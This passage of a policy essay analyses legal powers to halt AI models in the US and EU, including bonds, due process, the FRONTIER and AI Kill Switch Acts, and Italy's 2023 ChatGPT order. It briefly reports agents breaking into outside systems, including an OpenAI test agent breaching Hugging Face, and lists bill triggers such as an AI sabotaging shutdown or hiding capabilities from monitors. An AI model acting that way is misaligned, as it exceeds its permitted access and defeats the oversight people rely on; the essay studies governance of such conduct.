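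The order should state in writing what will end it. For the coding agent, the condition might be that outside testers make 3,000 varied attempts to extract another customer's code and all fail. The testers could then be 95% confident that such attempts succeed less than 0.1% of the time. The order should also specify who will run the test, the deadline, and which restrictions will end if the agent passes only part of it.

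Without written conditions for lifting a halt, a developer may fix the reported fault and then learn that the regulator wants something else. The developer also can't tell which repair to work on first, and its customers don't know whether to wait or switch to another product. The orders against the 737 MAX and Cruise each left the regulator to decide when it was satisfied.

The SEC's orders against Canadian Javelin show how hard it is to contest a halt without knowing the reasons for it. According to Brennan, the public notices contained only a standard sentence about the public interest. When the SEC finally agreed to hear Sloan, it required him to explain under oath why its undisclosed conclusions were wrong. Blackmun observed that a right to comment would be useless if nobody knew the basis for the suspension.

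Written conditions can also be badly chosen. A requirement to prove that nobody can ever jailbreak the model would amount to a permanent ban, because no test could prove it. If the condition lists the exact prompts that testers will use, the developer can block those prompts without fixing the underlying weakness. Testers should therefore keep some of their prompts secret. The regulator also needs to be able to add a condition when it discovers a different danger, much as *Sloan* would allow a second suspension for a second scheme, but it should have to give its reasons and the new evidence.

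### How an early order can bias the final decision

An interim halt is supposed to leave the final decision open, but the lock-in effect can bias that decision. Lynch (2014), in *The Lock-In Effect of Preliminary Injunctions*, argues that if refusing an injunction leads to irreparable harm, the judge has a motive to uphold the prediction behind the refusal, even when new evidence contradicts it. Lynch claims only that judges change their minds less often than they should.

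Cogdill (2024), in *The Law of Vibes*, adds that judges tend to be overconfident, so their first prediction may be too definite as well as hard to abandon. Cogdill cites Fatma Marouf, Michael Kagan and Rebecca Gill's study of 1,646 immigration appeals. In about half of the appeals that immigrants eventually won, the court had earlier refused to delay their deportation. This shows that early rulings are often a poor guide to the result, but it is weak evidence that judges find their first prediction hard to abandon, because the court later ruled for the immigrant in all of those cases.

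An experiment with 64 Swedish judges tested the effect more directly. The judges read eight criminal cases, deciding in some whether to detain the defendant before trial and learning in others what a colleague had decided. When they had ordered the detention themselves, they rated the evidence of guilt as stronger and were more likely to convict than when a colleague had ordered it. These were written scenarios about criminal defendants, so the size of the effect may not carry over to technical reviews of AI. Lynch concentrates on refusals, but the experiment suggests that imposing a restriction can also create lock-in, so an official who halts a model may later overrate the evidence against it.

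Other research is less clear, and committing to an early view does not always entrench it. In one experiment, legal professionals who had rated a piece of evidence reacted more strongly to a later piece pointing the other way than those who had read the first without rating it.

Agencies may have a similar problem for institutional reasons. Environmental Law Reporter's *Sierra Club v. Marsh* summarizes a ruling that the more an agency and a community have invested in a project, the less likely the agency is to change its decision on reconsideration. The court told judges to consider this "bureaucratic momentum" when assessing irreparable harm. A regulator that has spent months publicly defending a halt may find it as hard to reverse its decision.

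Lynch would require only "serious questions" on the merits, so that the judge never has to predict a winner. Cogdill proposes that a serious question and a threat of irreparable harm together create a presumption in favor of an injunction, which the other side can rebut with the balance of hardships or the public interest. A regulator could similarly write that a warning "justifies further testing" instead of announcing that the model is probably unsafe. The regulator would still need a rough probability to apply the error-cost rule, but it could state a range and list the results that would change it.

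Assigning the full review to someone else is a more direct safeguard, and the Swedish experiment supports it. It may not fully remove the bias, since the judges considered detained defendants less trustworthy overall. The same researchers also tested 80 law students. Some rated each piece of evidence before rating the whole, and the others rated only the whole. Those who rated each piece found the total evidence weaker, but their verdicts were no different, so a checklist is probably not an adequate substitute for a new decision-maker.

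A new reviewer needs time to learn the case, and in the fraud example a week's delay costs $7 million if the model turns out to be safe. A regulator can avoid most of this delay by appointing the second reviewer on the first day and letting the original team supply evidence but not vote on the result. Developers can do the same internally, so that the executive who decided to keep a model running doesn't also decide whether that was right.

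### Who pays for a wrongful halt

A private party that obtains a preliminary injunction in a US federal court must normally post a bond, from which the defendant can recover its losses if the injunction proves wrongful. Thompson (1994), in *Nintendo of America, Inc. v. Lewis Galoob Toys, Inc*, explained how this works for a technology product. Galoob had announced the Game Genie, a device that let players change Nintendo's video games, for instance to make a character immortal. Nintendo sued for copyright infringement and obtained an injunction a month later. The injunction kept the Game Genie off the US market for about a year, until Galoob won at trial.

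The trial judge estimated that Galoob had lost 1.6 million sales at a profit of $9.46 each, or about $15.1 million. Lost interest and the cost of stopping and restarting production brought the total to about $15.9 million. Nintendo's bond had started at $100,000, but the judge had raised it in two steps to $15 million, and Galoob received the full amount. Under the original bond, it would have recovered less than 1% of its loss.

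Nintendo argued that it had sued in good faith and that customers had merely waited a year to buy the device. The appeals court rejected both arguments and held that a wrongfully enjoined party should usually recover its provable losses up to the amount of the bond, partly because this discourages legally weak requests. Bray notes that judges often ignore the bond requirement, which makes the protection less reliable in practice.

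An AI developer that asks a court to halt a rival's model should have to post a bond for the same reason. A judge should be able to reduce the bond for an independent tester or a fraud victim who can't afford it. Bray also describes a "no-injunction bond", which the defendant posts to avoid an injunction. In the fraud example, the developer might deposit $60 million to compensate victims and keep the model running. This would work only if victims could trace their losses to the model and money could repair them, so it wouldn't work for a leak of medical records.

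English courts usually require a private claimant to give an undertaking in damages, a promise to pay for losses if the injunction proves unjustified. Public authorities are generally exempt, as the UK Supreme Court confirmed in *Financial Services Authority v Sinaloa Gold plc and others* (2013). The Financial Services Authority, then the UK's financial regulator, had frozen the assets of two companies it accused of promoting shares illegally, without giving an undertaking. Barclays Bank appealed to protect the interests of third parties, including its own. According to UKSC Blog's *New Judgment* (2013), the court reasoned that an authority enforcing the law acts for the public with limited funds, and that fear of compensation claims might deter officials from doing their duty. UKSC Blog's *Case Comment* adds that English law starts from the position that the state has no general duty to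 compensate people for actions that legislation authorizes. In the United States, Rule 65 exempts the federal government from posting security.

There is a reasonable case for compensating developers anyway. A developer whose model passes full review has lost money to protect the public, and a small company might not survive the loss. If the state had to pay, officials would have a reason to choose narrow restrictions and finish reviews quickly. Developers might also report their own faults more readily if they would be compensated for any resulting shutdown.

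But compensation moves the developer's loss to taxpayers without reducing it, so a regulator counting public costs should not lower the break-even probability because of it. Compensation could also distort decisions. Officials who must pay for wrongful halts, but not for wrongful continuations, will tend to leave dangerous models running. And an agency that has ordered a halt and will owe $15 million if the model passes has a strong incentive to fail it, which would make lock-in worse.

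A separate public fund, or one financed by developers, would reduce both distortions because the regulator's budget would not be at risk. It would also weaken the incentive to be careful, which is one of the main arguments for paying compensation. The fund could limit its cost by covering the expense of stopping and restarting a service but not lost profits, which are larger and harder to estimate. It should exclude developers that caused the mistake. Thompson discusses an earlier case in which the court refused to award damages to a defendant that had withheld a report that would probably have prevented the injunction. A fund that paid only developers would still leave out customers, such as the bookkeepers who lost a month's use of the model.

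## Deciding who may order a halt in the United States

US law gives nobody a general power to halt an AI model, so Congress would have to create one and decide who holds it. It could let an agency order a halt immediately, with court review afterward, as federal pesticide law does. Or it could require the agency to persuade a judge first, as the National Labor Relations Board must when it wants an injunction against an employer.

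The choice also changes who has to prove what. An agency that needs a preliminary injunction must justify the halt to a judge. If the agency can order the halt itself, the developer has to sue to lift it. The developer can ask the judge to suspend the order during the lawsuit, but courts decide such requests with much the same four factors they use for preliminary injunctions, and the developer has to show that it is likely to win.

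### When officials may act before a hearing

The Fifth Amendment forbids the federal government to take anyone's liberty or property without due process of law, which usually means notice and a hearing beforehand. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), a man whose disability benefits had stopped argued that officials owed him a full hearing first. The Supreme Court weighed three things:

1. The private interest at stake.
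2. The risk that the existing procedure would produce a mistake, and how much further safeguards would reduce that risk.
3. The government's interest, including the cost of those safeguards.

Eldridge lost, partly because he could have a full hearing later and collect back payments if he won.

These factors resemble the terms of the error-cost rule, but they determine how much procedure must come before a halt, not whether to order one. A one-day retest that catches most false warnings would be valuable and add little delay, but requiring a two-month trial before any halt could allow serious harm in the meantime. A developer has a better argument than Eldridge had in one respect, because the government normally owes nothing for a wrongful halt and a later hearing would not restore what the developer lost.

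The Court applied these principles to dangerous activity in *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981). A federal law required the Secretary of the Interior to stop a mine immediately if an inspection revealed an imminent danger to the public. Coal producers objected that this deprived them of a hearing. The Court upheld the law because officials may act first in an emergency if prompt review follows. A mine operator could ask for temporary relief, the Secretary had to answer within five days, and the operator could then go to court. The Court accepted that inspectors would sometimes close a mine by mistake but did not think this made the procedure unconstitutional.

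The mining law also defined the imminent danger that triggered a halt as one that could reasonably be expected to cause substantial physical harm before anyone could correct it. An inspector therefore had to compare the time until the harm with the time needed for a repair.

A model's customers would probably have no right to a hearing of their own. In *O'Bannon v. Town Court Nursing Center* (1980), the Court held that residents of a nursing home could not demand a hearing before the government withdrew the home's certification, even though they might have to move, because the government's action affected them only indirectly. A hospital that depends on a halted model would be in a similar position, so it would need a statute to give it a chance to be heard.

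### What a judge's approval costs and saves

Prior approval delays every halt, but it may prevent some wrongful ones. Suppose a judge takes three days to decide whether to allow a 30-day halt in the fraud example, and refuses 30% of requests for wrongful halts and 10% of requests for justified ones. The warning has a 40% chance of being right. As before, a halt prevents $2 million of harm a day if the warning is right and costs $1 million a day if it is wrong.

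| Effect of requiring approval | Harm of $2 million a day | Harm of $20 million a day |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful halts refused | Saves $4.9 million | Saves $4.9 million |
| Justified halts refused | Costs $2.2 million | Costs $21.6 million |
| Three-day delay | Costs $0.6 million | Costs $22.2 million |
| Total | Saves $2.1 million | Costs $38.9 million |

Requiring a judge's approval before the agency halts a model is worth the delay when the harm is moderate, but not when it is severe. In the severe case, more than half of the loss comes from the delay. A statute could avoid that part of the loss by letting the agency halt the model immediately and requiring a judge's approval to extend the halt beyond the first few days. Judges can also issue restraining orders within hours, so the need for speed is a weak reason to exclude them altogether.

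Expertise is a better reason to let an agency order a halt without a judge's approval. A judge who cannot tell a sound warning from a poor one will refuse both equally often, and in this example that makes requiring approval a net loss even if it causes no delay. An agency can employ engineers to interpret the tests. But it may also have a political motive or a reputation to protect, and its own engineers are badly placed to correct for that.

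### How the FRONTIER Act would work

The most detailed proposal for an agency that acts first is section 8 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a frontier model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". The power extends to developing the model and to the developer's own internal use of it. The July text sets out these stages:

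1. **Provisional order.** The Secretary can act on a "preliminary determination", before making a full finding. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first. The Secretary can skip this step if the danger is too imminent, but must explain why in writing and offer the chance promptly afterward.
2. **Hearing.** The developer has 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. The Secretary has to disclose all the information behind the order and show that "adequate evidence" supports it.
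3. **Final order.** The provisional order lapses seven days after the hearing decision, and after 45 days at the latest. Before it lapses, the Secretary can replace it with a final order, which requires a written finding that gives the facts and reasons.
4. **Renewal.** A final order lasts up to 90 days. The Secretary can renew it any number of times, but each renewal needs a new finding based on the facts at that time.
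5. **Rescission.** The Secretary must lift the order, in whole or in part, once the developer meets the criteria written into it or the imminent catastrophic risk has gone. The Secretary has 14 days to answer a developer's application.

Several of these terms avoid faults in earlier halts. The Secretary can restrict particular users, purposes or means of access instead of the whole model. Every order must state what would end it, which the orders against the 737 MAX and Cruise did not. The Secretary can issue a second provisional order only on materially different facts, a limit much like the one the Supreme Court placed on the SEC in *Sloan*. If the 45 days run out before the Secretary decides the hearing, the provisional order lapses and no final order can replace it.

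The hearing has limited independence because the Secretary who issued the order also decides the outcome, although a hearing officer chosen by the Secretary can conduct the hearing. The Secretary must consult the Under Secretary for AI Security, a new official who would oversee frontier models, but doesn't need that official's agreement. This arrangement risks the lock-in effect, because the Secretary reviews their own decision to halt the model.

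No court could review a provisional order until the Secretary issued a final one, except to hear a claim that the section or the Secretary's authority was unconstitutional. If the provisional order lapsed after 45 days without a final order, a judge might never consider whether the evidence had justified the halt. In the fraud example, a wrongful 45-day halt would cost $45 million.

After a final order, the developer can sue in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., which must set a schedule within 10 days. The halt continues unless the court suspends it, and the court can overturn it only if it is arbitrary or otherwise unlawful. Judge Harvey upheld the 2,4,5-T suspension under a similar standard, despite serious doubts about the evidence.

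It is uncertain whether this would satisfy *Hodel*. The hearing, the disclosure of evidence and the automatic expiry all help the government's case. But a mine operator could reach a court within about a week, while a developer would have to wait for the Secretary to finish. Congress could reduce the constitutional risk, with little loss of safety, by keeping provisional orders in force but letting a judge review them from the first day.

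The bill changes the injunction test for enforcement. If a developer violates an order, the government can ask a court to enforce it, and the court must do so without requiring proof of irreparable harm. The labor statute in *Starbucks v. McKinney* lacked such a clear instruction. A developer would also risk penalties of up to $10 million a day.

### What "imminent catastrophic risk" leaves open

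The trigger for a halt is an imminent catastrophic risk, which the *FRONTIER Act* defines as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". The Act defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with certain weapons, serious misconduct by a model without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control.

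In this definition, "imminent" describes the risk, not the harm. A model that creates a small risk today of an attack in ten years already poses a "present" risk. "Imminent" therefore excludes very little, since most risks worth acting on exist now or soon will.

That breadth would let the Secretary stop a developer from publishing dangerous weights even if any attack was years away. But the definition also allows an emergency order when a full review could finish long before any harm occurred. The mining law's approach would separate these cases by requiring the Secretary to find that the harm, or the last chance to prevent it, would probably come before the review ended.

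The definition also sets no minimum probability, so "material" could mean 10% or one in a million. A single figure would be a mistake, because the break-even probability depends on the size of the harm, but the bill doesn't require the Secretary to adjust the threshold accordingly.

The phrase "adequate evidence" adds more uncertainty. Federal rules for suspending contractors define it as enough information to support a reasonable belief that something happened. That would make it a standard of proof close to "reasonable grounds", which can be met at a probability below 50%. The bill does not adopt this definition, but a court might.

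Suppose the Secretary thinks there is a 30% chance that a model carries a 1% risk of catastrophe, and a 70% chance that it carries none. The overall probability of catastrophe is 0.3%. If the catastrophe would cost $1 billion, the expected loss is $3 million, far too little to justify a 45-day halt that costs $45 million. If it would cost $100 billion, the expected loss is $300 million and the halt is worthwhile. The Secretary could plausibly find an imminent catastrophic risk in both cases.

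They differ in that section 8 omits the comparison of harms, although the bill requires one elsewhere. Its general safety standard is whether a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and magnitude of both. Federally licensed independent organizations would apply that standard when they assess the largest developers. The Secretary could therefore suspend a model because a risk exists, even if the model passed its assessment because its benefits outweigh its risks.

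The Secretary "may" issue an order but need not, and so could choose to weigh benefits. A court might also find it arbitrary to ignore a severe loss that the Secretary already knew about, as the Ninth Circuit did in the dinoseb case. But even proof that a halt does more harm than good would not oblige the Secretary to lift it, because the criteria for mandatory rescission concern only the risk and the terms of the order.

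The bill's larger omission is that it never requires a full review. EPA's emergency suspension of a pesticide expires unless the agency begins proceedings to decide whether the product is acceptable. A final order under section 8 leads only to another finding about imminent risk 90 days later, so the Secretary could keep renewing a halt without such a review. The bill could fix this by requiring an independent assessment under the general standard before the first renewal.

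The bill deals better with added risk, because it excludes information that the public can already get in much the same form. But the exclusion counts only sources other than a "foundation model", the bill's term for general-purpose AI. If a rival's free model gives the same help, the exclusion does not apply, and the Secretary could halt one model even though criminals would switch to the other.

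Coverage is also limited, because only models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations count as frontier models. Commerce could raise that threshold but not lower it. As developers learn to train equally capable models with less computing power, dangerous models could increasingly fall below the threshold.

Finally, section 8 would be the only way for federal officials, including the President, to restrict a frontier model on the ground that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. An administration citing that risk could not use another statute to avoid the hearing and the time limits. But officials could still cite espionage or a less than catastrophic danger and use another power, such as the export controls behind the withdrawal of two Anthropic models in June 2026.

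### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in the U.S. House the same month, would give the Department of Homeland Security emergency powers. It would also require companies to maintain the technical ability to stop a system, cut off its users and shut it down completely.

Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026) describes the emergency power as covering systems that "can cause catastrophic harm". The text is narrower. The Secretary of Homeland Security must determine that a "covered incident" has already occurred, outside structured testing. There are four kinds:

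- A system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- Its unintended conduct causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage.
- It conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

For misuse by people, this is usually too late. In the fraud example, if the warning is right, the model does $4 million of harm a day, including the $2 million that a halt would prevent. A tester's report would not be enough, however convincing, and even if officials could count all the frauds together as unintended conduct, they would have to wait 25 days for the harm to reach $100 million. By then the 30-day review would be almost over.

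The trigger for unintended behavior by the system itself is very broad, because a loss-of-control scenario requires neither harm nor a risk of harm. A coding agent that starts a side project its user never requested might qualify. The main safeguard is that the Secretary's response must be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident. The coding agent's side project might justify suspending one account, but hardly a shutdown.

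The bill's exclusion for testing creates another gap. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill covers only systems offered to third parties and incidents outside structured testing. Lieu and Moran introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. That breach, which prompted the bill, began during an internal test of a model OpenAI had not released, so the power to order a halt might not have applied to it.

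New models may also escape coverage at first, because a company must have earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. If "technology" means a particular model, a model released this year would have no revenue from last year. The department could correct this by rule, because the bill tells it to update the definitions within 90 days and every year after that.

An order has no expiry date, and the bill provides no procedure for lifting one. The developer has 48 hours to petition the department to reconsider, and the department has five days to answer. If the department doesn't answer, the petition fails and the halt stays in place, whereas under the *FRONTIER Act* a delay by the agency ends the halt. The developer can also challenge the order in the D.C. Circuit within 60 days, and the bill doesn't require it to wait for a final order. The court could then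 suspend the halt if the developer satisfied the usual factors.

### Anthropic's two proposals

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which summarizes a framework the company published in June 2026, argues that the government should have the legal power to "block or deter" the deployment of any model, including Anthropic's own, that creates a significant risk of catastrophe. Civil penalties would depend on a company's global revenue and rise with repeated violations.

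Blocking a deployment takes the decision away from the developer, while a penalty deters bad decisions by making them expensive. Penalties can correct the developer's incentive to keep a profitable but harmful model running. They work poorly against a catastrophe that would cost more than the company is worth, because bankruptcy limits what it can pay.

The framework would apply to models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of the threshold in the *FRONTIER Act*, if the company also has large AI revenue or research spending. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and possibly Meta as the companies the framework would cover. Anthropic also asks for safeguards against misuse of the blocking power, but its summary gives no standard of proof, time limit or review procedure.

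A draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, which Politico published in October 2026, would let the government block a model only if it showed a court an imminent catastrophic risk. This strong safeguard would protect a developer against a mistaken or vindictive official, but it would also give the developer time and a chance to win before any halt began. Anthropic would benefit from that protection, which is a reason to examine the proposal carefully but not to dismiss it.

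If "imminent" refers to the risk, as it does in the *FRONTIER Act*, the government could meet such a test long before any harm was near. But courts might still consider irreparable harm, hardship and the public interest, because after *Starbucks* they apply the usual factors unless Congress clearly tells them not to.

| | *FRONTIER Act* (July 2026 text) | *AI Kill Switch Act* | Anthropic's proposals |
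|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Imminent catastrophic risk | An incident that has already occurred | June summary: significant risk of catastrophic harm. October draft: imminent catastrophic risk |
| Proof | Preliminary determination, then "adequate evidence" at a hearing | The Secretary's determination, with no stated standard | June summary: no stated standard. October draft: the government must convince a court |
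| Balancing | None required for an order | Response must be proportionate to the incident, with no duty to weigh benefits | June summary: no stated rule |
| Duration | Up to 45 days, then renewable periods of up to 90 days | No limit | June summary: no stated limit |
| Review | Agency hearing first, and a court only after a final order | Agency reconsideration within days, and the D.C. Circuit on a petition within 60 days | October draft: a court decides before the government can block the model |

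None of the proposals would require the decision-maker to compare the expected harm from wrongly halting a deployment with the expected harm from wrongly letting it continue. The *FRONTIER Act* has the best time limits, and the *AI Kill Switch Act* has the quickest route to an independent court. Congress could combine these provisions.

### A developer that won interim relief

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows why early access to a court can matter. The company refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then designated it a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with the government and with military contractors.

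Anthropic sued, and less than three weeks later, in March 2026, Judge Rita Lin of the federal district court in San Francisco granted a preliminary injunction. She found that the company would likely prove that the government had illegally punished it for publicly criticizing the Pentagon. In April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend a related designation under a different statute while it considered the case. It gave more weight to the military's control over its suppliers during a conflict than to one company's financial losses. Anthropic was still fighting the blacklisting in court when it published its June framework, according to The Next Web.

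The designation restricted who could buy from Anthropic and was not a response to a warning that a model was unsafe, so it was not an interim halt. But an official could order a safety halt with the same retaliatory motive. Under the July text of the *FRONTIER Act*, a developer that suspected retaliation might have to wait up to 45 days for a judge, more than twice as long as Anthropic waited. The bill's exception covers claims that the section or the Secretary's authority is unconstitutional, but does not clearly cover a claim that the Secretary used a valid power to punish a critic.

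The two rulings also show that the government could still act if developers had a right to sue. A developer would still have to satisfy the injunction test, and judges may defer heavily when officials cite national security. If the Secretary had real evidence of a catastrophic risk, the balance of hardships and the public interest would usually favor leaving the halt in place.

### Support, criticism and status in December 2026

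Obernolte argues that the *FRONTIER Act* would protect Americans from catastrophic risk while giving developers "clear rules of the road" (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Much of the criticism concerns state law rather than emergency orders. As introduced, the bill would bar states from imposing new transparency, audit and incident-reporting obligations on developers. In a letter to Senate leaders, the advocacy group ARI (2026) and a coalition that included Consumer Reports and FAR.AI asked Congress for binding safety standards set by the government and a federal minimum that states could exceed.

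*House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) reports that ARI, ControlAI, the Alliance for Secure AI and the AI Policy Network support the *AI Kill Switch Act*. It quotes the AI Policy Network's president as saying that "brakes are the reason cars go fast", and also reports the Trump administration's general argument that heavy restrictions could make the United States less competitive in AI. The brake analogy supports requiring a working shutdown mechanism better than it supports the power to order its use, because officials, unlike drivers who can see the road, would have little guidance under the bill on how much evidence is enough.

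Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, from a risk management blog, similarly criticizes undefined triggers in both the federal proposals and recommendations that California published in November. The exclusivity rule in the *FRONTIER Act* binds only federal officials, and the July text does not expressly stop a state such as California from ordering its own emergency halt, so a developer could win a federal hearing and still face a state order.

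Congress has enacted none of these powers. In late November the *AI Kill Switch Act* was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected caucus chair, wants it passed before this Congress ends in January. Otherwise it would have to be reintroduced. On November 19 Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the *FRONTIER Act*, published a summary of revisions that would let states keep laws that are more protective, but the revised bill text was still unpublished in late November.

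Other members of Congress have gone further. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes two new proposals, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act. Like the revised FRONTIER Act, both would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would also require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. A new model would therefore stay off the market by default during the review, without any emergency order, and the developer would have the stronger reason to produce the evidence quickly.

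## Using interim powers over AI in Europe

While Congress debates who may halt an AI model, European authorities already have several powers to do so. The EU's AI Act lets national regulators and the European Commission restrict AI systems and the models behind them. Data-protection and competition authorities also have interim powers, which so far have been used more than those in the AI Act.

### The European test for interim relief

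A company that challenges an EU measure in court must normally obey it until the judgment. To have the measure suspended in the meantime, the company must satisfy three conditions:

1. A prima facie case: at least one of its arguments looks serious enough to need a full examination.
2. Urgency: without the suspension, it would suffer serious and irreparable harm before the judgment. Lost money rarely counts unless it threatens the company's survival.
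3. Balance of interests: its harm without the suspension outweighs the harm that a suspension would do to others and the public.

A company must meet a fixed minimum on each of these conditions or it loses. But the minimum for the merits is low, closer to the Ninth Circuit's "serious questions" standard than to likely success. In *Austria v Council* (2001), the president of the EU's highest court added that a judge may consider the strength of the case when assessing the other two conditions, which partly restores the sliding scale.

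Pfizer challenged the EU's ban on virginiamycin, an antibiotic in animal feed, and lost in 2002. In 1999, while the case was pending, a judge had refused to suspend the ban, partly because, when weighing the interests, protecting public health took precedence over the company's losses. A developer that asked an EU court to lift an interim halt would face the same difficulty.

Judges must apply these three conditions. When an authority acts by its own order, legislation defines when it may do so. The table includes the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which is the EU's privacy law, and the Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms.

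| Legal basis | Who acts | Trigger | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 79 | National regulator | A risky system breaks the Act and its operator has not corrected it | Set by the regulator |
| AI Act, Article 93 | Commission | "Necessary and appropriate" | None stated |
| Regulation 2026/1755, Article 5(3) | Commission | Urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests, and a prima facie infringement | None stated |
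| GDPR, Article 66 | National data-protection authority | Exceptional circumstances and an urgent need to protect people's rights | Three months |
| Digital Services Act, Article 70 | Commission | Urgent risk of serious damage to users, and a prima facie infringement | Set in the order, renewable |
| Regulation 1/2003, Article 8 | Commission | Urgent risk of serious and irreparable damage to competition, and a prima facie infringement | Set in the order, renewable |

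Several of these provisions keep the first two conditions of the judges' test, but none expressly requires the authority to balance interests. EU law's general principle of proportionality forbids measures whose burdens are excessive for their purpose. A court could therefore demand at least a rough comparison of harms, but only after the authority has acted.

### National powers under the AI Act

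AI Act Service Desk's *Article 79* reproduces the procedure for national regulators:

1. A regulator with "sufficient reason" to think that an AI system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights evaluates whether it complies with the Act.
2. If it doesn't comply, the regulator orders the operator to correct, withdraw or recall it within a set period, normally 15 working days at most.
3. If the operator does too little, the regulator takes provisional measures to restrict or prohibit the system in its own country.
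4. The measures count as justified if neither the Commission nor another member state objects within three months, or within 30 days if the system breaches one of the Act's outright bans.

Most of the review therefore comes before the halt. The measures are provisional mainly because other countries can still object to them. If the coding agent were leaking customers' code, it could keep running throughout the evaluation and for another three weeks while the developer tried to fix it.

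The regulator must also find that the system breaks the Act, except when a high-risk system complies but is dangerous anyway. The EU has postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028, so for now the Act places few requirements on many systems.

National regulators have also lost authority over the best-known products. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the AI Office, part of the Commission, alone now supervises systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. It also supervises AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities still supervise some categories, including systems that courts, police and border authorities use, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator.

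The AI Office has the same powers as a national regulator over the systems it supervises, including the power to prohibit or recall them. A national regulator that suspects a violation can ask the Office to intervene. But the amending law, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), gives the Office up to four months to announce whether it will act, which is longer than the entire 30-day review in the fraud example.

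### The Commission's power to recall a model

*Article 93* of the AI Act allows the Commission to request that a provider restrict the supply of a general-purpose model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The request is close to an order because a provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Read literally, Article 93 requires less evidence for harsher measures. Before requesting measures to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission must have evaluated the model and found "serious and substantiated concern". The clause on restriction, withdrawal and recall has no such condition. A court might well apply the condition to both clauses, but a provider can't rely on that.

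In July 2026, the Commission gave itself a faster way to intervene. Article 5(3) of the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows it to order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. The wording resembles the competition rule in the table but omits "irreparable". It also requires only a risk of serious damage, so a small chance of a very large disaster could be enough. Such claims fail in US courts because *Winter* requires that harm be likely.

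The Commission must still make a prima facie finding that the provider has broken the AI Act. This is less of an obstacle for the most powerful models, because the Act requires their providers to assess and reduce systemic risks, and a credible warning of severe danger will often suggest that a provider has not done so.

The terms of the halt are less satisfactory. Article 5(3) sets no expiry date and does not require the Commission to state what would end the order. The same regulation lets a provider see the Commission's file only after the provider receives preliminary findings in a case that may lead to a fine, which could be long after an interim order. General EU law entitles companies to be heard before a decision that harms them, but a provider might have to respond without seeing the test results behind the warning.

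The power's legal basis is also open to challenge. The Commission adopted the regulation under two articles of the AI Act that let it set the details of model evaluations and fining procedures. A developer could argue that a power to keep a model off the market is more than a detail, and that only the EU's legislature could create it.

The Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on August 2, 2026. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier publicly discussed the strongest of them on September 11, after agents had broken into outside systems. He said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Regnier's phrase "extreme cases" does not appear in Article 93, so it suggests how the Commission intends to use the power but does not bind it.

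The Commission's known steps since then have been much milder. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on October 14 that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) says the AI Office had sent both companies requests for information after judging the documents they had volunteered insufficient. Some lawyers think the Act's research exemption covers testing. The Commission does not appear to have restricted, withdrawn or recalled any model.

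### Italy's 2023 order against ChatGPT

Data-protection authorities stopped AI services well before the AI Act existed. On March 30, 2023, Italy's authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. Ten days earlier, a bug had exposed some ChatGPT users' conversation titles and some subscribers' payment details to other users.

The Garante gave several other reasons. OpenAI had not told people how it used their data and seemed to have no legal basis for collecting it to train its models. ChatGPT sometimes produced false statements about people, and nothing prevented young children from using it. The order restricted data processing rather than the chatbot itself, but a chatbot can't answer users without processing what they type, so OpenAI blocked access from Italy.

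On April 11 the Garante published its conditions for lifting the order. OpenAI had until the end of the month to publish a privacy notice, identify a proper legal basis for training, let people object to the use of their data or have errors corrected or erased, and ask users their age. It had until September to introduce an age-verification system. OpenAI restored the service on April 28, about four weeks after the order. Written conditions with staged deadlines probably helped keep the halt short, because OpenAI knew what to fix first.

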